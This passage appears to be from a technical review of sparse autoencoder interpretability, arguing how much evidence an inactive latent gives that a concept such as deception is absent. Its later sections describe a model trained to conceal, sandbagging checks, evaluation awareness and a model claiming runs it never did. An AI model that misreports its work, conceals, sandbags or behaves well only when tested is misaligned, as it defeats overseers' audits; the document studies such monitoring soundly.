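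To test real activations, they trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept the dictionaries that reconstructed the activations well. For each manifold, they then added the most useful latents one by one and measured how much of the manifold's variation the chosen latents could reconstruct. This share kept growing even after the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions the manifold occupied. None of the SAE designs achieved compact capture, and the pattern fits dilution.

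A single zero from a latent for years could be misleading. Most of the SAEs had latents that respond to the last digit of a year, so they activate once every ten years along the manifold. Other latents carry information about the decade. A latent for years ending in 7 should be zero on "1984". But someone who had seen only its strongest examples, perhaps "1987" and "1997", might label it "late twentieth-century years" and conclude from the zero that the text concerns another period.

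### Recovering the group from patterns of silence

If a reader needs the whole group of latents to tell "another value" from "no value", they need to know which latents belong to the group. Similar decoder directions are one clue, and they were enough for Engels and colleagues to find the weekday circles. But latents for the same variable can also have perpendicular directions, as those at 90° and 180° do on a circle of eight latents.

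Bhalla and colleagues therefore look at which latents fire together and which exclude each other. They reduce each latent to sᵢ = +1 if it is active and −1 if it is silent, and fit a model borrowed from the physics of magnets, the Ising model:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of latents and the second over single latents. The term hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how latents i and j are related after controlling for all the other latents. It is positive if they tend to fire together and negative if one tends to be inactive when the other is active. Capture produces positive couplings within a group, shattering produces negative ones, and dilution produces a mixture.

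The eight latents on the circle form 28 pairs. In eight of them, the latents are neighbours and fire together on a narrow band of values. The other 20 pairs never fire together at strength 1. If the variable is absent from most inputs, neighbours get positive couplings and the rest get negative ones, so the average sign is (8 − 20)/28, or −0.43. Bhalla and colleagues classify a group by comparing this average with a threshold, so whether the circle counts as shattered or diluted depends on the threshold they choose.

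One study compared five measures of similarity on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. Two of the measures, Ising couplings and the rate at which one latent fires when another does, separated the three groups most clearly. Cosine similarity between decoder directions and ordinary correlation between activation values failed to separate them. A larger search based on the couplings found groups for temperature, colour and political bias without using any labels. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

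Patterns of inactivity across many inputs can therefore be informative even when a single inactive latent is not, but they don't establish why two latents exclude each other. Latents for "singular" and "plural" would be mutually exclusive without any continuum between them, and so would "starts with S" and the latent for "short" that absorbed part of its role. Bhalla and colleagues call their search a workaround because latents that respond to several things at once make the couplings less clear.

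### Giving each variable its own block

Another approach builds the groups into the dictionary before training. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) replace single latents with blocks of a few directions. Their block-sparse featurizers apply the sparsity rule to whole blocks. In two of their three designs, the k blocks with the largest norms stay on and the rest become zero. The coordinates within an active block can take any value, positive or negative.

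This separates the two kinds of continuity. The norm of a block measures how strongly the concept is present, and the position within the block gives its value. On the circle from earlier, a two-dimensional block would be (−0.17, 0.98) at 100° and (0, 1) at 90°. The zero in the second case is part of the value. There is reason to think the variable is absent only when the entire block is zero. Even then, the block may be zero because it ranked below k others.

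Fel and colleagues tried the method on the well-known curve detectors in the image model InceptionV1. Earlier work had found neurons, and later SAE latents, that each respond to curves in a narrow range of orientations. One block stayed active at every orientation and represented all of them as a connected loop. So when an SAE latent for 90° curves does not activate on a 180° curve, the network still represents that curve on the same manifold. On artificial data with known manifolds, the best-matching block explained 93% to 97% of the variance in a manifold's contribution, compared with about 53% for a single unit of an ordinary TopK SAE.

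Later tests were less favourable. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) used 128 artificial features, half of them straight and half curved. Blocks recovered 77% of the variance on average, compared with 36% for an SAE, or up to 65% when the SAE's latents were grouped after training. But some manifolds were split between two blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. The two blocks usually covered different dimensions of the same manifold and often did not fire together, so one could be silent while the other represented the variable. A new selection rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%.

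Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, used labelled objects in photographs to encourage the featurizer to represent each concept in one group. They also tested categories whose labels they had withheld from training. For each, they picked the best single group and set its threshold so that it responded to about 5% of images without the object. The best group responded to 66% of images with the object and stayed below its threshold on the remaining third. A version with the same training losses but without their method of initialising the groups responded to 59%.

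### Concepts as regions

A block can represent any position in its subspace, however far out. In the DINOv2 study, Fel and colleagues propose a more restrictive geometry, the Minkowski representation hypothesis, in which a concept is a bounded region around a few landmark points called archetypes. An activation is then the sum of a few mixtures, each from a different group of archetypes. The weights in a mixture are never negative and add up to 1. A patch of rabbit fur might be mostly "rabbit" among the animals, mostly "brown" among the colours and mostly "fluffy" among the textures.

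The hypothesis takes its name from the Minkowski sum, the set of points obtained by adding every point of one region to every point of another. A transformer's attention layers compute such sums. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with non-negative weights that add to 1, and the layer adds the outputs of its heads. The hypothesis also draws on Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, in which a concept is a convex region, so anything between two members is also a member. Membership in that theory weakens with distance from a prototype, but the language-model activations that Bolik and colleagues tested predicted human typicality ratings poorly.

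If the hypothesis is right, a latent can be inactive in the middle of a scale. Suppose the archetypes "white" and "black" lie on opposite sides of the SAE's origin, at equal distances. A grey shirt is an equal mixture of the two, so it falls on the origin and has a projection of zero on both the "white" and "black" latents. Neither latent activates, though the network has represented the shirt's colour as grey. Knowing the mixture weights would allow a firmer inference: if the colour group is in use and "white" has a weight of zero, the other colours must share all the weight. An inactive SAE latent doesn't support that inference because it measures a projection rather than a weight.

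Fel and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary. Straight lines between two DINOv2 activations soon left the region where real activations lie, while paths through neighbouring activations stayed close to it. Mixtures of about ten archetypes per image reconstructed the activations as accurately as the SAE did, despite tighter constraints. The archetypes also formed clusters that tended to be active together. Other geometries could produce each of these results.

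The hypothesis makes concepts hard to identify from activations, because the same region can be a sum of different parts. A regular hexagon, for instance, is the Minkowski sum of three line segments, and also of two triangles. If a network's activations filled this hexagon, we could not tell from them alone whether the network has three scales with two ends each or two variables that each mix three archetypes. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to decide between such possibilities.

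It also predicts that steering an activation along a direction strengthens a concept only until the activation reaches the archetype, after which further steering takes it out of the region. This could explain why steering often stops helping at large strengths, though leaving a curved manifold would have the same effect.

### When on and off are enough

Some features may still be discrete. If a feature has one direction and is either absent or present at a standard strength, as in the discrete case that Michaud and colleagues analyse, a single latent can represent it completely, and recording that latent as on or off loses no information. Whether a passage is in Arabic script is nearly such a feature, but the Arabic latent that did not activate on "al-" shows that a dictionary can still divide it between latents.

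On-off features can also describe a variable with many values if the values are well separated. If each breed of dog has its own direction and only one breed appears at a time, the latent that fires identifies the breed, and its activation value adds only intensity. A silent "beagle" latent could mean another breed or no dog, so the other breed latents are still needed to tell which. Days of the week come close to this in ordinary text, where they form seven clusters. On-off latents for the days would identify Tuesday correctly but would not show that it lies next to Wednesday on the circle of days. Mistral 7B uses position on that circle to add two days to Monday.

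Olah points out that each ray of a manifold has a fixed meaning, so a single direction can also be enough to probe for one property chosen in advance, even if that property belongs to a larger continuous feature. To test for Tuesday, a reader can measure the projection onto Tuesday's ray and choose a threshold that excludes Monday and Wednesday, though a reading below that threshold means only that the activation does not clearly represent Tuesday.

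A tiled dictionary may also preserve the value. Bhalla and colleagues argue that an SAE with good reconstruction must preserve the geometry of the activations somewhere in its latents, because the decoder rebuilds the activations from the latents alone. Their comparison of SAEs supports this, as individual latents differed considerably between SAEs but jointly encoded a very similar arrangement of values for a given manifold. For days and colours, the continuous arrangement was visible in the space spanned by the decoder directions of just three latents. It was clearer when the researchers projected the original activations into this space than when they used the three latents' activation values, which suggests that some of the loss occurs when the encoder sets small readings to zero.

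How well the reconstruction works depends on the layer. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) analysed 844 public SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The shape of a layer's activations was a better predictor than depth alone of how quickly reconstruction error fell as dictionaries grew. In a separate experiment with 150 artificial manifolds, the error fell more slowly for manifolds with more dimensions, and strongly curved manifolds kept a larger error even in the widest dictionaries. On such a manifold, the whole group of latents may miss part of a variable's value, and adding more latents may not recover it.

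## How much evidence an inactive latent gives

For deciding whether a concept is absent, how often the latent fails to activate when the concept is present matters more than why it fails. Researchers can measure that rate and use Bayes' rule to convert it into the probability that the concept is present even though the latent is inactive.

### From sensitivity to a probability

Three rates describe how well a latent detects a concept:

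- sensitivity, the probability that the latent fires when the concept is present
- the false-positive rate, the probability that it fires when the concept is absent
- precision, the probability that the concept is present when the latent fires

In a July 2024 note for Anthropic, Turner, Jermyn and Batson use "specificity" to mean precision, although in medicine the word means the probability that a healthy patient tests negative.

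Suppose 100 of 1,000 passages mention an animal, so a randomly chosen passage has a 0.10 chance of mentioning one. An "animals" latent with a false-positive rate of 0.01 activates on 9 of the 900 passages without animals and is inactive on the other 891. If its sensitivity is 0.93, it is also inactive on 7 of the passages with animals, so a passage on which it is inactive has a 7 in 898 chance of mentioning one, or about 0.008. If its sensitivity is only 0.2, it is inactive on 80 passages with animals, and the chance is 80 in 971, or about 0.08, which is only slightly below the original 0.10.

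In general, if p is the probability of the concept before looking (the prior), s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, then

P(present | silent) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The table gives this probability for three priors, with f at 0.01.

| Prior | Sensitivity 0.93 | Sensitivity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00007 | 0.0008 |
| 0.10 | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.45 |

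Both values in the top row are tiny, mainly because the concept is rare. An auditor using the less sensitive latent could truthfully report a 99.9% probability that a rare behaviour is absent from a passage, but the probability would have been almost as high without checking the latent.

High precision doesn't make a latent's inactivity more informative. If the prior is 0.10, the latent with a sensitivity of 0.2 fires on 29 of 1,000 passages, 20 with animals and 9 without, so firing raises the probability of an animal from 0.10 to 0.69. Firing multiplies the odds of an animal by s/f, which is 20 here, and inactivity multiplies them by (1 − s)/(1 − f), which is 0.81. The factor for firing can be large even if the latent misses most instances of its concept, but the factor for inactivity is close to zero only if the sensitivity is close to 1.

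A latent's firing rate limits its sensitivity. If it fires on 1% of passages and 10% of passages mention animals, it can fire on at most a tenth of the passages that mention animals, even if it never fires wrongly. So at least 9% of the passages where it doesn't fire mention animals. This check needs only a rough estimate of how common the concept is.

### Rating real passages for a concept

To measure sensitivity, a researcher needs passages that contain the concept whether or not the latent fires on them. To find such passages, Turner and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens for relevance to each of four concepts, on a scale from 0 to 10. The concepts were the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. Each came from a latent that Anthropic had presented as an example from its dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet.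 The researchers used a generous rule, counting a detection if the latent fired on any token of the snippet.

The bridge appeared too rarely to analyse. For the other three concepts, the example latents did not activate on most snippets containing the concept, even those Claude rated as highly relevant. For each concept, the table shows one such snippet and the latent that activated on the most snippets rated 9 or 10.

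| Concept | A relevant snippet the example latent missed | What the most sensitive latent responds to |
|---|---|---|
| brain sciences | proteins that stop nerve fibres growing through scars | methods in studies of human subjects |
| transit infrastructure | when to bore a tunnel and when to blast it | no clear interpretation |
| tourist attractions | the moats of Angkor Wat | the history of tourist attractions |

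The last of these latents fired on every snippet rated 9 or 10 but missed some snippets when the researchers lowered the cut-off. The other two show that sensitivity is of little use without precision. A latent that fires on commas would be active in nearly every 128-token snippet, whatever the topic.

The example latents may have missed instances of their own concepts, or their descriptions may have been too broad. The description for brain sciences covered neuroscience and any related academic research on brains or minds. A latent for a narrower part of that field would score badly against this description even if it never missed an instance of that part. Turner and colleagues concluded that the loose descriptions did not fit the latents perfectly. They also found other latents that covered some of the missed instances, including one that fires near the word "brain". But they could not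 account for every clear instance of a concept with a group of interpretable latents, so checking a whole family of latents may also miss some instances. Anthropic presented these results as preliminary.

### Sensitivity to look-alike texts

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu avoided the problem of bad descriptions by working only from examples. They collected 15 excerpts on which a latent fires and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts with the same traits. They measured sensitivity as the share of these new texts on which the latent fires. In early trials, they also gave the model an automatically generated label, and the resulting texts activated the latent less often. They suspect that some labels are too general and imprecise.

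They applied the method to dictionaries of different sizes for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The ranges in the table come from dictionaries with different sparsity levels. Dictionaries with more active latents per token had higher sensitivity.

| Latents in the dictionary | Average sensitivity | Latents excluded by a filter |
|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 0.92 to 0.94 | 51% |
| 1 million | 0.85 to 0.87 | 79% |

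Some latents are much less sensitive than the average. In one dictionary of a million latents, 1,347 of those tested had labels that scored at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Across all the tested latents, the correlation between label score and sensitivity was only 0.24, so a good label is no substitute for measuring sensitivity.

A latent might also fail to fire because GPT-4.1-mini wrote a poor imitation. Annotators compared 102 texts with a latent's real excerpts without knowing where each text came from. The set contained 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the latent, 24 real excerpts, and 16 texts written for unrelated latents. The annotators rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the real excerpts, compared with 83% of the real excerpts themselves, and called only one failed text unrelated. The latents,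 rather than poor imitations, therefore caused most of the misses, at least for the latents with high-scoring labels that this check covered.

The filter is a more serious limitation. Tian, Tian and Hu tested only latents that fired at least 15 times in two million tokens, which leaves out rare concepts. They also cut each excerpt to about 20 tokens and dropped any latent that no longer fired on at least 90% of its own excerpts. The second rule produced the exclusions in the table. They needed it to distinguish insensitive latents from ones that require more context, but it favours latents that respond to short, local cues.

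They also tested 112 smaller dictionaries from SAEBench, where average sensitivity was 0.83 before applying this rule and 0.98 after. The true average for a whole dictionary is unknown because the 0.83 figure includes both real misses and failures caused by missing context. Sensitivity fell as dictionary size increased in all seven SAE designs in that collection, including Matryoshka SAEs, but only slightly among the latents that the rule kept. For Gemma 2 2B, the average for those latents was 0.984 in dictionaries of about 4,000 latents and about 0.98 in dictionaries of 65,000.

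### When the label is broader than the examples

None of these averages is the right number to put into Bayes' rule for a named concept. Suppose an "animals" latent fires only on wildlife writing. Its 15 excerpts all come from wildlife writing, so the imitations are wildlife writing too, and the latent might fire on 93% of them. If wildlife writing makes up a fifth of the passages that mention animals, and the latent fires on 2% of the rest, its sensitivity to animals is

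0.2 × 0.93 + 0.8 × 0.02 ≈ 0.2

One latent can have both of the sensitivities in the earlier calculation, each measured against a different description. Its inactivity on a passage is good evidence that the passage is not wildlife writing, but poor evidence that the passage mentions no animals.

The look-alike test also tends to miss the exceptions that feature absorption creates. If a "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short", that word will not be highlighted in its excerpts, so the imitations would include it only by chance. Ruling out a named concept requires passages selected for that concept, as in the work of Turner and colleagues. The look-alike test only shows whether the latent responds reliably to text like its known examples.

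### Concepts without a latent

If the dictionary has no latent for a concept, a reader may use the one with the closest label instead. That latent could be no more likely to fire when the concept is present than when it is absent. In that case, the factor (1 − s)/(1 − f) is 1, and the latent's inactivity does not change the odds that the concept is present.

Olah argued in another of Anthropic's July 2024 notes that most of a model's features may have no latent. An Anthropic SAE had resolved 13 million features in Claude, including features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. But Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and which streets cross. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has a hundred or more such businesses, streets and parks, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion. Features for people and memorised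 passages could add many more.

Olah compares these unseen features to dark matter, which astronomers know only from its effects. Each is so rare that the training data would contain few examples of it. Dictionary learning may remain unable to find the rarest features unless it becomes much more efficient, which Olah considers possible but very uncertain.

Olah's estimate assumes that every item the model knows has its own feature. A model could instead represent a coffee shop by combining features for its street, type of business and name, much as the meta-SAE of Leask and colleagues rebuilt the "Einstein" latent from more general parts. Fewer features would then be missing than Olah's estimate suggests, but there would still be no single latent whose inactivity shows that a passage is not about that coffee shop.

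The reconstruction error is another sign that a dictionary misses something. The two large dictionaries that Bussmann and colleagues compared on Gemma 2 2B left more than a quarter of the variance in the activations unexplained. Part of this error may come from active latents whose values are slightly wrong, so its size doesn't show how many concepts are missing. But a concept represented in the error could be present while every latent that might indicate it is zero.

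### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

Chance also affects which concepts get a latent. Two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different dictionaries just because they started from different random weights. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which the overlap between two standard SAEs was sometimes as low as 30%, and argues that a better design can avoid much of this inconsistency.

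Their measure matches the latents of two dictionaries one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity between paired decoder directions, ignoring sign. TopK SAEs trained on a language model's activations scored 0.80. The researchers also used artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions, where they could compare each dictionary with the true features. On that comparison, TopK scored 0.97 and a standard SAE scored 0.63.

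Song and colleagues also describe conditions under which two TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of the latents. One condition is that the encoder returns the exact feature values for every permitted combination of features. The argument behind the amortisation gap suggests that real SAEs can meet this condition only approximately, so the 0.80 is stronger evidence for the claim than the theory is.

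A score of 0.80 does not show whether matched latents are silent on the same inputs. The measure ignores minus signs, so it can pair latents that point in opposite directions, the same problem Bal found in a toy network. It also ignores the encoder, where absorption causes errors. A more direct test would run both dictionaries on the same passages and compare where the matched latents fire. If only one of five dictionaries has a latent for a concept, a reader using any of the other four would find no active latent for it on any text.

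### "No deception latent fired"

Suppose an auditor runs an SAE over a model's transcripts and none of the latents labelled "deception" fires. This shows that none of those latents met its condition for firing at one layer on those tokens. To conclude that the model did not deceive anyone, the auditor also needs to know how reliably the latents fire when the model itself deceives. If they were labelled from passages about liars and fraudsters, they could fire when the model writes a story about a con artist but not when it misreports its own work.

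Measuring this sensitivity requires transcripts known to be deceptive. One source is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a post on LessWrong, applied a public SAE to such a model, released by Anthropic. After correcting for the number of latents tested, it found 43 that differed between responses where the model concealed something and responses where it confessed. The difference recurred in other releases of the data, but only when the analysis was limited to the model's responses. It disappeared when the latents were pooled over the whole conversation. An auditor who pooled them this way could have reported that no latent distinguished concealment from confession, even though the same SAE contained the evidence.

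A large number of tokens would make up for low sensitivity if the latent's misses were independent. Suppose a latent has a sensitivity of 0.2 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, the prior probability of deception is 0.10, and a deceptive transcript would show its deception at 20 tokens. With independent misses, the latent would miss all 20 with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 0.01. Inactivity at all 20 would then lower the probability of deception to about 0.0016.

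But the misses are unlikely to be independent, because the 20 tokens share a context, a speaker and a kind of deception. If the latent does not respond at the first token, it probably won't respond at the other 19. In the extreme case where one reading determines the rest, 20 inactive readings give no more evidence than one, and the probability stays at about 0.08.

The probability of deception may therefore never fall below a certain point, however much text is examined. Suppose false statements and misleading omissions each have a prior probability of 0.05, and a latent responds well to false statements but never to omissions. If the latent stays inactive over a long text, that can rule out false statements but gives no evidence against omissions. If false positives are ignored, the probability of deception cannot fall below 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053.

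The same caution applies to a group of latents. If two latents each have a sensitivity of 0.8 and miss independently, both miss 4% of the concept's instances. If they miss the same instances, both miss 20%. If each covers what the other misses, which can happen with orderly feature splitting, they never both miss. The individual sensitivities are the same in all three cases, so researchers have to measure how often the whole group is inactive when the concept is present. Each added latent also adds its own false positives.

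Audits that use SAEs often rely on active latents rather than inactive ones. Der, Kamath and Thompson explain in a June 2026 note for Anthropic that researchers typically start from a transcript with worrying behaviour and look for important latents that are active in it. Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of activations, many of which concern syntax or other things irrelevant to safety.

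To reduce that number, they averaged the activation vectors over each turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. They tried this on activations from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using a conversation in which the assistant gets a number puzzle wrong. The ordinary SAE's strongest latents were about arithmetic and digits, while the new SAE's strongest latent was about incorrect answers to such puzzles. A model acting as judge preferred the new SAE's description of a turn 77% of the time. But the new descriptions were less distinctive. The judge could use them to pick the right turn out of ten 74% of the time, compared with 95% with the ordinary SAE's descriptions.

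Averaging over a turn also changes what an inactive latent means. If a feature appears with strength 5 on one token of a 500-token turn, it adds 0.01 to the average, which is probably too little to activate a latent. An inactive turn-averaged latent is therefore weak evidence against a single deceptive phrase, though it is stronger evidence against something that runs through the whole turn.

### Latents compared with trained probes

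An auditor who knows which concept to look for can train a linear probe on labelled examples instead of searching a dictionary. Peng and colleagues summarise two large comparisons from 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B and on the latents of an SAE for the same model, using 113 tasks such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The classifiers trained on latents did no better, even when labelled examples were scarce or unevenly distributed, or when some labels were wrong. Wu and colleagues tested how well different methods detected 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B. Four simpler methods beat the SAE, including a linear classifier and asking a language model whether the concept was present.

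Peng and colleagues argue that this is because the latents come from the activation vector and reconstruct it imperfectly, so they cannot contain more information about the concept than the vector does. The comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues also favored SAEs in one respect, because a classifier can combine many latents, while an auditor may watch only one.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found much the same for lies. It compared probes trained on Gemma 2 27B's activations, about two-thirds of the way through the network, with probes trained on SAE latents from the same layer. The probes on latents had equal or slightly lower average scores on most datasets. The main exception was a setting that pressured the model to cause harm, where latents improved some individual scores and seemed to help separate deception from other safety-related signals. The SAE had therefore kept most of the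 information about lying, at least at the one layer tested. Any single "deception" latent could still be unreliable, because the information can be spread over many latents.

A probe is also more practical for checking whether a concept is absent, because it gives a score on every input. An auditor can use labelled data to choose a threshold that catches, say, 95% of known cases, and then measure how many false alarms it causes. SAE training sets a latent's threshold by weighing reconstruction against sparsity, and doesn't account for how serious it would be to miss the concept. An auditor can regain some control by setting a new threshold on the latent's pre-activation. Both methods still need suitable examples. A probe trained on false statements may give low scores to misleading omissions, and those scores would be no better evidence than an inactive latent.

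Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for than for detecting known ones. If a latent leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protest attract more readers, the researcher can label the headlines for that concept and test the idea without using the latent again. A latent that misses half the relevant headlines can still supply the idea, even though it would miss half the cases if used as a detector. They don't rule out a role for SAEs in detection, and they cite some recent positive results.

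### How system cards report an absence

AI companies' system cards describe the tests a model went through before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, includes a review of the model's internal activity. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary, an automated pipeline identified SAE latents for concepts such as deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), awareness of being evaluated, and distress, then periodically sampled transcripts from the later stages of training. An earlier card, for Claude Opus 4.5, describes how Anthropic used the activations of such features to follow up cases of deception by omission that had already appeared in its evaluations.

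Later in 2026, Anthropic's reviews used a tool from its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that turns an activation vector into a written explanation. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an investigator, itself a Claude model, that reads transcripts with the help of these explanations. In one case, Mythos 5.1 told a user that one version of a game program had won "in my runs", but the explanations at those tokens indicated that the model had never run the program.

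Written explanations of activation vectors raise the same difficulty, although they have no latents. A short explanation cannot mention everything a vector represents, so an auditor would need to know how often explanations omit deception when it is present. The September review reports what the explanations revealed but does not give this rate. It also drew mostly on transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, from an early snapshot of the model, so it was not designed to estimate how common hidden deception is in unflagged transcripts.

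The card mostly describes absence carefully. It says monitoring "did not find any instances" of long-horizon strategic deception, which leaves open the possibility that the search missed some. It also gives enough numbers for a rough calculation about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Anthropic sampled 500 transcripts from tests of chemical and biological capabilities and had a model grade them for sandbagging. None scored above 1 out of 10.

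If a grader that would catch every case finds none in n random transcripts, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 500 transcripts, this limit is 0.6%. If the grader catches only a fraction s of cases, the limit becomes 3/(ns), which is 3% for the same 500 transcripts when s is 0.2. The same formula applies to an inactive latent, provided its false positives are rare and the sampled transcripts resemble those the auditor cares about.

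That last condition is hard to meet if models can detect when they are being tested. Anthropic writes in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage", although this awareness had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. If a model behaves well because it is being tested, a deception latent could correctly stay inactive throughout the evaluation, and making the latent more sensitive would not solve that problem.

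The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 scores the internal evidence for states such as evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the scale. A score of 1 means the state is "absent from the readouts", which correctly limits the claim to what the tool produced. Scores of 2 to 5 cover faint signs of the state, as well as clearer signs that have no link to the model's behaviour. Scores of 6 or higher mean the readouts connect the state to a concrete choice.

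On evaluation awareness, 43% of the audit transcripts scored 6 or higher, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The other 57% includes scores of 2 to 5 as well as scores of 1, so the state was not necessarily absent from those transcripts. cheema makes a related complaint that the card leaves the overall prevalence unclear and gives little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour.

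Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closest to the form that Bayes' rule suggests. It expresses an absence as a probability, calling severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely". Three of its four arguments work like a prior, because they bear on how likely the problem was before anyone tested the new models. They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, and the way the new models were trained. The fourth argument is the alignment assessment itself.

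Each argument alone supports only a verdict of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into a stronger verdict is reasonable if they could fail for different reasons, just as two latents give more evidence than one if they miss different cases. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. That could weaken two of the arguments at once, because the argument from experience with earlier models also depends partly on how those models behaved in Anthropic's tests.
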